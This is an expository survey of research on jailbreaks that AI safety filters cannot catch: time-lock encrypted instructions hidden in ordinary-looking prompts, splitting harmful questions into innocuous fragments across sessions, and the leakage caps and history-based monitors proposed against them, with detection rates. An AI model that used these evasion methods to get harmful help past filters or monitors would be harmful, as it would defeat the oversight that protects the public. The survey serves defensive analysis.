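In the proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful instruction, using the puzzle's solution as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted instruction together look like random bits. The attacker also has a program that imitates ordinary users' prompts, using random bits to choose what to write. The attacker replaces those random bits with the puzzle and the encrypted instruction. The resulting prompt looks like any other the program writes, as long as the program's prompts are varied enough to have room for the hidden bits.

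Ball and colleagues then construct a model that recovers the bits from the prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and follows it. A filter without time to solve the puzzle cannot distinguish the disguised bits from random ones, so it cannot reliably distinguish the prompt from an ordinary one.

The theorem covers filters whose running time grows more slowly than t^ε, where t is roughly the time the constructed model spends on each token (a word or part of a word) and ε is some number below 1 that the theorem does not specify. If t is a trillion steps and ε is 0.5, the limit is about a million steps, a million times fewer than the model takes. If ε is 0.9, the limit is about 63 billion steps, only about 16 times fewer. Both figures ignore constant factors, which the theorem also leaves unspecified, so we cannot tell from it whether a particular filter is enough faster than a particular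 model for the result to apply.

Companies run filters much smaller than their models because large filters are slow and expensive. Ball and colleagues cite Llama Guard 4, a filter from Meta with about 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), far fewer than the largest models have. A filter with as much computing power as the model could solve the puzzle, and the theorem does not cover it. In 2025, Ball and colleagues argued that such a filter would make little sense, since a company could use it in place of the model and would then have to make sure the filter itself was safe. By 2026, they had concluded that companies must spend at least as much on safety as on capability.

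The theorem proves that some model would decrypt and obey the hidden instruction, but not that any model on the market would. The model constructed in the detailed proof starts with a set of harmful prompts and checks whether the decrypted instruction is among them. A company that trains its own model has no reason to give it this behaviour. The result matters more to an outside body, such as a regulator, that has to filter a model it cannot inspect, and Ball and colleagues recommend giving auditors access to the model's internals.

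If the attacker and the model cooperate, the result extends to much stronger filters. When they share a secret key, or the model has a public key that the attacker can use, no polynomial-time filter can detect the hidden instruction. (Polynomial time is the usual standard for feasible computation.) Ball and colleagues noted in 2025 that the shared key can also serve as a one-time pad for a single prompt. That version needs no cryptographic assumption, so unlimited computing power would not help the filter. A related theorem covers filters that rewrite prompts instead of refusing them, if a hidden watermark can survive the rewriting.

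In a theorem by Ball and colleagues, output filters fail even when they have more computing power than the model and receive both the prompt and the answer. The proof relies on a measure of harm constructed for the purpose. The model hides a time-locked message in an ordinary-looking answer, and the answer counts as harmful if the unlocked message is harmful. Calculating this measure can take exponential time, which no practical filter has.

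They interpret the measure as the answer's eventual effect on the world, and give the example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that the firm exclude certain clients. Such harms may be hard to foresee, but the theorem provides no evidence that they are as hard to recognise as the constructed harm. They accept that an output filter is easy to build when harm is easy to recognise.

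Ball and colleagues also tested two real filters on 1,097 jailbreak prompts. Llama Guard 2 let 34% through and ShieldGemma let 79% through. When the prompts were encoded in five simple ways, Llama Guard 2 let through 66% to 88% and ShieldGemma 78% to 92%. But the conversations given to the filters also contained the decoded prompts. Since the filters had the plain text, they did not fail for lack of computing time, so these failures are better evidence of weak filters than of the barrier in the theorem.

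They describe a follow-up study by Fairoze and colleagues (2025) in which an attack worked on systems then in public use, including Gemini 2.5 and Grok 3. These systems decoded hidden instructions and produced harmful answers, so the behaviour of the constructed model in the proof is less far-fetched than it sounds, at least for models of that generation.

Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) presented the mathematics to general readers as proof that filtered models "can never be completely safe". That is a reasonable description of a worst-case theorem, but a company cannot use the theorem to estimate how often its own filter will fail.

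The time-lock attack is irrelevant to someone who asks A, B and C. It is a kind of jailbreak, since the prompt contains a whole harmful request that the model must decode and obey for the attack to work, whereas a fragment contains no hidden request. A filter with more computing power or a model that ignores hidden instructions could stop the time-lock attack, but neither would reveal who is going to combine three plain answers. The attacker in the proof imitates legitimate users' prompts but wants something those users are not asking for, whereas in the mosaic argument both groups want the same answers.

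| Result | Kind of limit | What the filter sees | Does a filter with unlimited computing time escape? | Do legitimate users who send the same requests matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rice's theorem | Undecidability | A program, in the prompt or the answer | No, although it could in principle judge programs with bounded memory | No |
| Encoding theorem | Missing information about the user's code | The answer only | No if the code could be anything; yes if it is ordinary encryption with a short key | No |
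| Mosaic prompts | Missing information about the other requests and the plan | One request and its answer | No | Yes: their needs are the reason for permitting the pieces |
| Time-lock results of Ball and colleagues | Computation | The prompt, or the prompt and the answer | Yes, unless the attacker and the model share a one-time pad | Only as cover: the attacker imitates ordinary prompts |

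## The case for limiting leaked information instead of judging requests

A filter that judges one text at a time cannot stop someone who combines permitted answers, as mosaic prompts show. In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov and colleagues propose that a company limit how much any user could learn about forbidden subjects from all the answers together, instead of deciding whether a request is malicious. The same limit applies to everyone, so the company doesn't have to tell attackers from students. But the limit also makes the answers less useful to students, and much of the paper's mathematics is about how large that loss must be.

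### How much an answer leaks

Unlike a jailbreaker, an inferential adversary can succeed by degrees. This person starts with some beliefs about the answer to a malicious question and does well if the model's replies move those beliefs towards the truth. For a question with one correct answer, Glukhov and colleagues define impermissible information leakage as

leakage = final belief × ln(final belief ÷ initial belief).

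Suppose an attacker choosing among four options gives the correct one a 25% probability. If the model's replies raise this to 90%, the leakage is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.25), or about 1.15 nats. When many answers count as forbidden knowledge, such as every working version of a piece of malware, the leakage is the sum of this quantity over all of them.

The logarithm alone measures only how many times larger the belief became. By that measure, a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% would be as serious as a rise from 10% to 90%, although the smaller rise leaves the attacker almost as ignorant as before. Multiplying the logarithm by the final belief gives 0.02 nats for the small rise and 1.98 nats for the large one.

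Mutual information, the standard measure of how much one thing reveals about another, averages the change in belief over every possible answer. Glukhov and colleagues reject it because it also includes what the attacker learns about harmless answers. If an attacker with four equally likely options becomes certain of a harmless one, the gain in mutual information is ln 4, or 1.39 nats. A defence that had to limit mutual information would try to prevent this gain, even though the impermissible leakage is zero and the company has no reason to object.

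### A cap on the total

Glukhov and colleagues define an "information censorship mechanism" as any procedure that changes or withholds replies so that the expected leakage stays below a fixed limit ε. The limit must hold for every starting belief in a chosen collection and every choice of k requests.

Nobody can check every combination of k requests. Glukhov and colleagues therefore prove a composition theorem, which starts from the leakage of one reply. If no single reply leaks more than ε, then

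total leakage over k replies ≤ kε + a dependence term.

The theorem covers mechanisms that ignore earlier requests, since an attacker can always open a new conversation. It includes the dependence term because some replies reveal more together than separately. For example, one reply might be a random key and another a message encrypted with that key. Neither reveals anything alone, but together they reveal the whole message. The term disappears if the model's replies are deterministic, or independent of each other once the true answer is fixed. The total leakage is then at most k times the limit for one reply.

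The mechanism they work out in detail comes from survey research, where randomised response protects people who answer sensitive questions. The company releases the model's reply with probability t and otherwise sends something uninformative, such as a blank. Blanks leak nothing, so the expected leakage falls to t times its former value. To meet the limit, the company sets

t = permitted leakage per reply ÷ worst-case leakage of an unprotected reply,

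or releases everything if this comes to more than 1.

Suppose an unprotected reply leaks 0.5 nats in the worst case, and the company will tolerate 0.5 nats in total over ten independent replies. Each reply may then leak 0.05 nats, so t is 0.1 and the company releases one reply in ten, whoever is asking.

The cap limits only the average, so, as with any random refusal, one in a thousand attackers who ask for A, B and C once each will still get all three in full. The company must also know that no one can send more than ten requests. If an attacker can send 100 from accounts that the company cannot link, the company can answer only one in 100 to keep to the same total.

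### When small leaks add up to a large one

The proof of the composition theorem also assumes that the attacker's beliefs and the model's replies are parts of a single probability distribution, which implies that the replies leave the attacker's beliefs unchanged on average. This is reasonable from the viewpoint of an attacker who doesn't know what the replies will be. But a company's model can often give the correct answer, and each reply then moves the attacker's beliefs towards it.

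Suppose an attacker gives the correct plan a probability of 1%, and the answers to A, B and C each multiply the odds by ten. One answer raises the attacker's belief from 1% to 9.2%, a leakage of 0.20 nats. All three raise it to 91% and leak 4.1 nats, well above the limit of 0.61 nats suggested by adding their separate leakages. Each answer leaks little on its own because the formula weights the rise in belief by the final belief, which is 9.2% after one answer but 91% after all three.

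Choosing a more cautious starting belief does not fix this. An answer of this strength can leak at most about 0.93 nats from any starting belief, and three times that is still only 2.8 nats.

The theorem still holds for what the attacker expects to learn. An attacker who gives the plan a 1% chance expects most replies to count against it, and those replies bring the average down. But a company that wants to keep a working plan secret cares about what its true answers reveal, and adding up the leakage of individual replies can badly understate what a set of fragments reveals. The company would have to limit the leakage of the whole set directly, which means dealing with the huge number of combinations that the theorem was meant to avoid.

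### What legitimate users lose

Under randomised response, if blanks are worthless, every legitimate user gets a fraction t of the value they would otherwise get, or a tenth in the example above. The company could use blanks only for sensitive subjects, but it would then have to show that replies on all other subjects leak almost nothing, and fragments often look like requests about those subjects.

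A more elaborate mechanism might do better, so Glukhov and colleagues also prove a limit for all of them. They measure usefulness by how much information a legitimate user gains about their own question. For any forbidden question, this gain cannot exceed the sum of:

- the permitted leakage ε;
- whatever the user would still not know after learning the answer to the forbidden question;
- whatever the reply reveals about harmless answers to the forbidden question.

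The forbidden question with the smallest sum sets the limit, so adding to the list of forbidden questions can only tighten it.

Suppose a student is considering four equally likely possibilities, and so has 1.39 nats to learn. Suppose also that ε is 0.05 nats and the last item in the list is zero. If the answer to the forbidden question would completely settle the student's question, the student can learn at most 0.05 nats under any mechanism. If it would only narrow the possibilities to two, the limit is 0.74 nats. If the two questions are unrelated, the limit is 1.44 nats, which is more than the student needs. The unavoidable loss therefore falls on people whose questions overlap with forbidden ones, who are largely the same people a classifier would wrongly flag.

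Glukhov and colleagues hope that AI safety will follow the path of privacy research. Organisations used to publish records with the names removed, until researchers identified people by combining the details that remained. In 2006, Cynthia Dwork proposed differential privacy, which adds enough noise to published results that no single person's data can affect them much.

The comparison shows why checking each reply separately is not enough, but the remedy of adding noise may not transfer as well. Noise works in statistics because an analyst usually wants an average over many people, and noise can hide each individual while leaving the average roughly accurate. But when a student and an attacker both want the answer to A, noise that hides it from the attacker also hides it from the student.

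### An experiment with hazardous questions

Glukhov and colleagues tested the attack but not their proposed defence. In 2024 they compared splitting with the PAIR jailbreak and also measured leakage, using the probability that the small model assigned to the correct option before and after it consulted the larger one. The questions came from WMDP, a multiple-choice dataset used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge, and the larger model's safety filter had flagged all of them as unsafe.

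Glukhov and colleagues reported these averages, with standard errors for the leakage:

| Method | Small model | Leakage, biology | Leakage, chemistry | Flags per attempt, biology | Flags per attempt, chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Mistral 7B | 0.95 ± 0.22 | 0.48 ± 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Splitting | Llama 8B | 0.59 ± 0.09 | 0.38 ± 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| PAIR | Mistral 7B | 0.43 ± 0.12 | 0.32 ± 0.12 | 1.15 | 2.07 |
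| PAIR | Llama 8B | 0.28 ± 0.06 | 0.16 ± 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.58 |

They don't give the base of their logarithms, so these figures are safer to compare with each other than with the values in nats above. Splitting leaked more than twice as much information as PAIR in three of the four comparisons, and all three differences were statistically significant. In the fourth, which tested Mistral on the chemistry questions, the difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.32).

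They suggest that PAIR did worse because its prompt had two conflicting goals, to get past the filter and to obtain a clear answer to a question the filter was there to block. Splitting could gain information from every reply. On one biology question, it raised the probability the small model assigned to the correct option from 10% to 98.5%, a leakage of about 2.25 nats.

The conference version, from 2025, used 744 questions and added computer security, more filters and more target models. The researchers trained one target model to forget hazardous knowledge, which cut its own score on the full set of WMDP questions from 66% to 37.5%. Splitting questions worked about as well against this model as against the others, possibly because the fragments relied on ordinary knowledge that the training had left in place.

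Splitting also failed in many cases. Sometimes the small model wrote a question about a program without including the program. Some purely factual questions could not be split, so the model repeated the original question.

These results are probably better evidence of the two methods' relative strength than of real-world danger. Domain experts did not consider the WMDP questions explicitly dangerous. The multiple-choice format also helped the attacker, who only had to recognise the right answer in a list, whereas a real attacker would usually have to come up with it.

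### How many requests an attacker needs

A company that cannot prevent leakage might at least hope to make an attack slow. In *Bits Leaked per Query*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, Kaneko and Baldwin relate the number of requests an attacker needs to I, the mutual information between one reply and the secret the attacker wants. They measure it in bits, and one bit is about 0.69 nats. Their main theorem states that an attacker who accepts a probability ε of failure needs at least

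log₂(1/ε) ÷ I

requests. (Here ε is a failure rate, not a leakage limit.)

The theorem cannot be right for the simplest secrets. If the secret is a yes-or-no fact with even odds and the model reliably reveals it, I is 1 bit. For a 1% failure rate the formula then demands seven requests, although one is enough. Kaneko and Baldwin also derive a safer version for a secret with K equally likely values:

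requests ≥ [(1 − ε) log₂ K − 1] ÷ I.

With 1,024 possible values, a 10% failure rate and half a bit per reply, the attacker needs at least (9 − 1)/0.5 = 16 requests. For a yes-or-no secret, this version gives a negative number, which is a valid lower bound but too weak to limit the attacker.

In both versions, halving the leakage per reply doubles the minimum number of requests. Kaneko and Baldwin found the same relationship when they attacked seven models with methods that adapt each request to the previous replies. The attacks took about a thousand requests when the attacker could see only the text of the replies, about a hundred when the attacker could also see the probabilities behind the model's choice of words, and a few dozen when the attacker could see the model's full reasoning as well.

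A company can hide word probabilities without inconveniencing most of its users. It can't as easily reduce what a good answer to A reveals, because legitimate users want that answer. Kaneko and Baldwin studied attempts to extract hidden instructions, forbidden outputs and erased text, so their request counts don't apply to split tasks. Someone who needs three complete answers may need only three requests, and a company can hardly set its usage limits that low.

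### Better models and more useful pieces

How much an attacker learns also depends on how good the model is. In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) study what happens as models get better at answering harmless questions that someone later combines. They compare a company's model with an idealised reference, the distribution of answers implicit in the training data. A model with enough capacity and unlimited data would reproduce this distribution exactly. Better training reduces Δ, the average relative entropy per answer of the reference with respect to the model.

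An attacker asks k harmless questions in separate sessions and combines the answers. Liao and colleagues define the composed risk as the probability that the combination is something forbidden. They prove that the model's composed risk differs from the reference's by at most

√(kΔ/2).

The relative entropies of k independent answers add up to kΔ, and by the data-processing inequality, combining the answers cannot increase this total. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is therefore at most √(kΔ/2).

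With five questions and a Δ of 0.01 nats, the bound is 0.16, so if answers from the reference would produce a forbidden result 60% of the time, the model's answers will do so between 44% and 76% of the time.

The theorem does not imply that better models are always more dangerous. It only requires the model's risk to approach the reference's risk, which may be low, and the model's risk could fall toward that level as well as rise toward it. Liao and colleagues call the result conditional because risk carries over only if the training data already contain the scattered ingredients.

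The bound is also very loose for answers of ordinary length. It becomes uninformative once kΔ reaches 2, because two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1. Δ covers the whole answer, so small errors add up. If a model's excess loss is 0.02 nats per token, Δ reaches 2 for a single 100-token answer. Companies also deliberately move their models away from the training data by training them to refuse some requests.

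Liao and colleagues tested the idea more directly with 600 harmful aims, fifty in each of twelve areas. A model without the usual refusals turned each aim into five neutral questions and combined the answers. The researchers varied only the model that answered the questions. Four other language models compared the combined results in pairs and chose the one that offered more practical help. Within the Qwen and Gemma families, answers from larger models generally led to more helpful results than answers from the smallest.

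Refusals provided little protection. Across eight models and 24,000 answers, a judge model classed 3.2% as complete refusals and 7.2% as partial ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 partly refused 19% of the time, more than any other model, yet its combined results had the highest average usefulness score, 0.98 out of 1. Its partial refusals often included relevant facts along with the warning. DeepSeek's model completely refused 11% of the questions and did worse than the larger Qwen and Gemma models in the paired comparisons, perhaps because a complete refusal provides no information to combine.

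The scores are weak evidence of real danger. Even the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 0.85, so the scale barely separates a very weak model from a strong one. The judges also often disagreed. When they compared GPT-5.2 with the largest Qwen model, all four chose the same winner for only 123 of the 600 aims. No human experts checked the judgments. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how much splitting a request adds over asking for the whole thing. They also did not test how well an attacker would do with no answers. Glukhov and colleagues' measure includes that comparison because it starts from what the attacker already believes.

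### Whether a company could use the cap

To set the cap, a company has to know the worst-case leakage of a reply, which depends on attackers' starting beliefs, and it cannot observe those. A reply that takes an attacker from 25% confidence to certainty leaks 1.39 nats. Going from 1% to certainty leaks 4.6 nats, and the leakage grows without limit as the starting belief approaches zero. If the company permits 0.05 nats per reply, it can release 3.6% of replies if it assumes that nobody starts below 25%, but only 1.1% if it lowers that minimum to 1%. The guarantee therefore depends heavily on which beliefs the company considers, and the theorems take that choice as given.

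The worst case for C may be an attacker who already has A and B. A company that wants a guarantee must therefore treat each of the three as the last missing piece, however ordinary it looks. Most technical knowledge is the last piece somebody needs to do something harmful, so a worst-case cap would block much of what makes the service useful. The company could instead estimate leakage by running test attackers, as Glukhov and colleagues did. This is practical, but it measures only what those attackers managed to learn.

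Even a perfect measurement of information would not measure danger. Someone may know which of four procedures works and still lack the skill or equipment to carry it out. A nat about a trivial detail also counts as much as a nat about the critical step.

A model can also make people more capable without giving them any information in the strict sense. A time-lock puzzle fully determines its own solution, so an ideal reasoner who has the puzzle learns nothing from seeing the solution, but seeing it saves a real person a very long computation. Similarly, a programmer who could write a certain tool in a month gains a great deal by having it today.

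The proofs also rely on ideal reasoning in another way. Glukhov and colleagues show that further processing of the replies cannot increase the leakage. This is true for someone who has already drawn every possible conclusion from them, but real attackers can learn more by thinking harder. In the experiments, some small models gained more information than others, and Glukhov and colleagues expected later models with better reasoning to extract significantly more. A company that measures leakage with today's attackers may therefore underestimate how much a better attacker could later learn from the same replies.

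Accounting for knowledge available elsewhere has the opposite effect, lowering the measured leakage. In the experiments, the starting belief was what the small model knew without a search engine or a library. Suppose a search would have raised an attacker's belief from 25% to 85%, and the company's model raises it to 90%. The leakage is 1.15 nats measured from 25% but 0.05 nats measured from 85%, which would let the company release the reply under the limit in the earlier example.

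If the baseline were what a diligent searcher could find, a company could answer most students' questions freely, since textbooks cover them. But the measure would then leave out the time and expertise that the model saves an unskilled attacker, which may be the main help the attacker gets from it.

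## The case that a history of requests reveals what single requests hide

A cap on leaked information applies to everyone, so students lose useful answers along with attackers. Developers of stateful monitors prefer to distinguish the two groups by using everything a person has asked so far instead of only the latest request. This approach is compatible with the error bounds for single requests because request histories have their own distributions. Two groups may send the same individual requests but combine them very differently.

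### Rare combinations of common requests

Suppose each legitimate user has a 1% chance of asking for A in a given month, and independently the same chance of asking for B and for C. The chance that a legitimate user asks for all three is then 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. A malicious user who needs all three always asks for them. If a service has a million legitimate users and 100 malicious ones, about 10,100 people ask for A, and one in 101 of them is malicious. About 101 people ask for all three, and 100 of them are malicious.

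The law-matching bound implies that a rule that reacts only to A catches at most 10% of attackers at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The bound no longer limits detection for the full set, because only one legitimate user in a million matches that set.

In this example a request for A is already somewhat suspicious, since attackers send it a hundred times as often as other people. But a combination can be informative even when single requests provide no evidence. Suppose every user sends three requests. Each request from a legitimate user is equally likely to be for A, B or C, whatever that user asked before, while a malicious user asks for each one once, in random order. A third of each group's requests are for A, a third for B and a third for C, so the total variation distance between the groups is zero when requests are considered singly. Only 6 of the 27 possible sequences contain all three,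 so legitimate users send such a sequence 22% of the time, while malicious users always do. The distance between the groups is therefore 0.78 when whole sequences are considered. The two groups have the same marginal distributions, which describe requests one at a time, but different joint distributions, which describe how requests occur together.

The one-in-a-million figure assumes that legitimate users ask for A, B and C independently, but people's questions tend to come in related groups. If a tenth of those who ask for A are working on something that also needs B and C, then 1,000 of the million legitimate users ask for all three. That is a thousand times as many as independence predicts, and only one in 11 of the people who ask for all three is malicious. A supporter of monitoring could reply that few harmless projects need exactly the same pieces as a harmful one, and that a company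 may want to look at anyone who asks for them all. This is a good reply when the list of pieces is long and specialised, but a weaker one when the pieces are three common programming questions.

Combinations also become more common as histories get longer. If a legitimate user has a 1% chance of asking for A in any month, the chance of asking at least once in two years is 21%. The chance of asking for all three in that time is about 1%, so about 10,000 of the million legitimate users would have done so even though their questions were unrelated. A company can avoid this by only counting requests made close together, but it then misses anyone who spreads their requests out.

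### How weak evidence accumulates

A history can also help when each request provides only slight evidence. Suppose some feature of the wording appears in 57% of malicious requests and 50% of legitimate ones. A request with the feature multiplies the odds that the user is malicious by 1.14, and one without it multiplies them by 0.86. For a malicious user, the logarithms of these factors average about 0.01 nats per request, which is the relative entropy, and they add up to an average of about 1 nat over a hundred independent requests.

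In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a sequential test for deciding as early as possible when evidence arrives piece by piece. The test keeps a running total of the logarithms of the likelihood ratios and stops when the total crosses an upper or lower boundary. *An Information Theoretic Analysis of Sequential Decision-Making* (2015) explains that the stopping time is random because it depends on the observations. A blatant user might reach the upper boundary in a few requests, while a careful one might take hundreds. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no test with equally low error rates needs fewer observations on average. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) restates this result along with Wald's lower bound.

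To keep its false-positive rate at or below α, a company can flag a user when the total reaches ln(1/α). A legitimate user's total has at most a probability α of ever getting that high, however long the company watches. A malicious user's total rises on average by the relative entropy per request, so the company needs about

requests ≈ ln(1/α) ÷ relative entropy per request.

For α = 1% and 0.01 nats, this is 4.6 ÷ 0.01, or about 460 requests. Reducing α to 0.01% doubles the number to about 920.

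A company that tolerates some misses can decide sooner. If β is the miss rate, Wald's bound on the average number of requests from a malicious user is

requests ≥ [(1 − β) ln((1 − β)/α) + β ln(β/(1 − α))] ÷ relative entropy per request.

The expression in brackets is the relative entropy between the verdicts on malicious and legitimate users. By the data-processing inequality, the verdicts cannot contain more evidence than the requests. With α still at 1%, the minimum falls to about 380 requests for a miss rate of 10% and about 160 for a miss rate of 50%.

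The task is harder because legitimate users differ from one another. *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas, 2025) proves a lower bound for the case where the company must keep its false-positive rate below α for every one of many possible legitimate distributions. As α approaches zero, the required number of requests is still ln(1/α) divided by a relative entropy, now calculated for the legitimate distribution that most resembles the malicious one. If the relative entropy between an attacker's requests and security researchers' requests is only 0.001 nats per request, the company needs about 4,600 requests at α = 0.01, even if all other legitimate users are easy to distinguish from the attacker. If some legitimate group's sequences match the attacker's exactly, the relative entropy is zero and no amount of history is enough.

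Malicious people also use their accounts for ordinary work. If only one in ten of a malicious user's requests belongs to the harmful aim, the feature in the example appears in 50.7% of that user's requests. The relative entropy per request falls to about 0.0001 nats, a hundredth of what it was. The company then needs about 47,000 requests, of which 4,700 are fragments, ten times as many as before. A monitor can avoid much of this loss if it can identify which requests deserve attention.

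Most people with a harmful aim would finish long before the company had seen 460 requests. The split tasks in one widely used dataset take three to thirteen requests each, with a median of seven. To gather 4.6 nats from seven requests, a monitor needs about 0.66 nats from each, enough to nearly double the odds. Requests as innocuous as A, B and C are unlikely to provide that much individually. When an aim takes few requests, a history therefore helps mainly if the combination is distinctive. In the first example above, asking for all three provides 13.8 nats.

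The calculations also treat requests as independent. If the 7-point difference comes from a lasting trait of the person, such as their first language, every request reflects the same trait, and the hundredth adds almost no evidence beyond the first. A company that treats such requests as independent will be far too confident in its flags.

### Monitors that read one person's history

Models refuse more often when they can see all the parts of a harmful task together. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) gave nine models the subtasks of two harmful aims, phishing and making an incendiary weapon. The models provided at least half of the harmful components in 18.7% of runs when all the subtasks came in a single prompt, 26% when they came one after another in a single conversation, and 37.4% when each went to a fresh session. Refusals also accounted for fewer of the failures in separate sessions.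 For two of the nine models, the rate did not rise meaningfully.

In 2025, Chen Yueh-Han, Nitish Joshi and colleagues proposed a dedicated sequential monitor, a language model that rereads all the requests so far whenever a new one arrives and judges whether together they serve a harmful goal. They also published DecomposedHarm, the dataset with a median of seven requests. People checked its split tasks, and each harmful task has a label marking the request at which the harmful goal becomes achievable. Pramod and colleagues report that mixing in random harmless subtasks made the harmful goals harder to recognise.

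Pramod and colleagues used 582 harmful and 583 harmless tasks from this dataset in a benchmark of about 6,200 conversations. Google's Gemma 4 played the agent and simulated its tools. Monitors using two of Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues' prompts caught 94% and 95% of harmful tasks while wrongly flagging at most 10% of harmless ones. The best monitor had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.96. AUC is the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen malicious case higher than a randomly chosen legitimate one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

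These scores are less impressive as evidence for using histories, because a monitor that read only the agent's current message already had an AUC of 0.90. Much of the evidence was therefore visible in single messages. The monitors were also poor at finding where the harm happened. Pramod and colleagues marked a window in each harmful conversation, from the agent's first harmful commitment to its execution of the user's goal, and checked whether each monitor's first flag fell inside it. For the monitor with the AUC of 0.96, it did in only 17% of harmful conversations, and for the best of the others, in 50%.

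Almost all the misplaced flags came too early. Many of these early flags were on preparatory steps, and a company would welcome an early flag if the monitor had correctly predicted where the requests were leading. But one of 21 early flags that Pramod and colleagues inspected came before anything harmful had appeared in the conversation. Allowing flags up to four messages before the window raised the monitors' scores by 14 to 27 percentage points, so part of the problem is where the window begins.

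A longer record only helps if the monitor can find the relevant parts of it. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*. To find questions worth splitting into fragments, they generated 4,800 candidates and kept those that safety-trained models refused, stronger unguarded models agreed on, and weaker models usually got wrong. This left 50 multiple-choice biology questions and some on computer security. When a weak model asked GPT-5 the biology questions directly, it got 1.3% right. The best jailbreak raised this to 18.7%, and splitting raised it to 50.6%, although GPT-5 answered only about half of the fragments.

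To test detection, they compared these fragments with fragments of other biology and security questions that leading models were willing to answer. Llama Guard 3, an off-the-shelf filter that judged fragments one at a time, had an AUC of 0.60. Training it on examples of the same attack raised this to 0.76. They then simulated users with 10 to 400 past requests and kept a buffer of up to 30 requests that the trained filter rated most suspicious. When Llama 3 70B judged the whole buffer instead of single requests, its AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86. The smaller Llama Guard's AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the benefit depends on how well the model reasons about what it reads.

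The buffer is a practical way to monitor accounts that mix harmful and ordinary requests. A monitor that reread only the latest requests worked well when half of them were harmful, but failed when ordinary requests pushed the harmful ones out of view. The buffer did better, though its false positives still rose substantially as the harmful share fell. Even an AUC of 0.86 would mean catching only about 21% of malicious users at a false-positive rate of 1%, if the scores of malicious and benign users followed bell curves of equal width.

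Isak and Dressman's monitor, Magnet, keeps a checklist instead of a buffer. Experts list the components each kind of attack requires. A language model then reads the assistant's answers in each session and records which components they contain. Magnet adds these to the user's list and never removes any. Once the list covers a chosen fraction of an attack's components, Magnet flags the user. This comes close to testing directly for the combination of A, B and C, and it ignores users' stated reasons, which are easy to invent.

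On 336 scenarios, Magnet caught 75.0% of attacks, compared with 44.6% for a monitor that judged each session separately. A monitor that kept the 20 most suspicious messages caught 72.0%, so most of the gain came from having the history at all. Magnet's checklist held up better when one session appeared 25 times in the history. Magnet's detection rate fell from 73% to 66%, and the other monitor's from 59% to 43%.

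However, because the list only grows, long-standing legitimate users also accumulate components, as in the two-year example. These tests were too short to show this weakness. Magnet can also recognise only attacks that an expert has already broken into parts.

### Monitors that must first find the history

If the company does not link a person's sessions, the monitor has to identify which requests belong together. Ordinary search by meaning is poorly suited to this because requests that serve the same aim may be about quite different subjects. Liao and colleagues trained a small encoder, a program that turns text into a list of numbers, to place requests close together when they serve the same aim. For each new request, their system retrieves the nearest earlier ones, and a language model judges the group.

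Liao and colleagues tested it on reworded versions of split tasks from Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues. A Llama 3.1 8B judge detected 49.5% of harmful aims with one retrieved request and 76.5% with five. With five, about 91% of its harmful verdicts were correct. Liao and colleagues also gave the judges five requests that all came from the same aim, as a perfect retriever would. The four judges still missed between 22% and 38% of harmful aims. Better retrieval therefore cannot solve the whole problem, because a judge may have most of the pieces and still fail to detect the harmful aim.

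Retrieval worked well among unrelated requests. When Liao and colleagues hid the fragments among 50,000 real queries from WildChat, the encoder's top match belonged to the right aim 95.7% of the time. Adding five requests per fragment that were close in meaning but served other aims reduced this to 77.2%. When they also added the fragments of 24 other aims, the five encoders they tested matched only 51% to 62% of harmful fragments to the right aim, compared with 88% to 96% of harmless ones. Similar requests caused most of the difficulty, so the volume of unrelated traffic is unlikely to be a company's main problem.

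TwinGate, Sun and colleagues' monitor, uses a similar encoder and no account information. It was trained to place fragments of the same harmful aim near each other and away from harmless requests, using thousands of aims that were each split in several ways. It blocks a new request that lies close enough to any earlier one. The first fragment always gets through because there is nothing to compare it with. On average, TwinGate first intervened at the 2.65th request. Requiring three similar earlier requests instead of one would have cut its detection rate from 77% to 51%.

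TwinGate also worked against attackers who adapted to it. An automated attack that succeeded about 99% of the time without a defence succeeded 9% of the time against TwinGate, and at most 18% when the attacker knew its internal workings. One reason is that TwinGate stores failed attempts, which makes later requests that serve the same aim easier to recognise.

However, TwinGate does not test whether one person has asked for A, B and C. If 10,000 legitimate users ask for each of them every month, the store always contains all three, so their presence is not evidence of a plot. TwinGate can only succeed if its trained encoder can distinguish the fragments themselves from ordinary requests. When a second encoder finds that a new request nearly repeats an earlier one, TwinGate reuses the earlier verdict. This avoids many false positives, but a student and an attacker who ask for A in the same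 words get the same verdict.

A 2026 monitor by Brown and colleagues clusters similar transcripts. When a cluster contains enough that look weakly suspicious, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together. The monitor adds almost no delay to about 99% of traffic. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, it caught 81% to 87% of attack campaigns at false-positive rates of 2.4% to 3.1%, while an ordinary monitor caught 75% at 2.7%. With a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one, it needed a false-positive rate of 4.3% to catch 85%.

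Six people also spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor with full knowledge of how it worked. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions, as the accumulation argument predicts. Within a single conversation, the rate rose early and then levelled off, so more text does not always provide more evidence. Brown and colleagues conclude that the method helps when fragments leave enough repeated, related evidence for clustering. Three short questions on different subjects might leave very little such evidence.

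### What the successes have in common

In all these tests, the monitor could see the relevant history, and the legitimate traffic differed in content from the malicious traffic.

| Monitor | Requests it can connect | Legitimate traffic in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential monitor of Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, as tested by Pramod and colleagues | One conversation | Other tasks, also split into several requests |
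| Buffer of Brown and colleagues (2025) | One user's requests | Fragments of questions that leading models answer |
| Magnet, by Isak and Dressman | One user ID | WildChat conversations and failed attacks |
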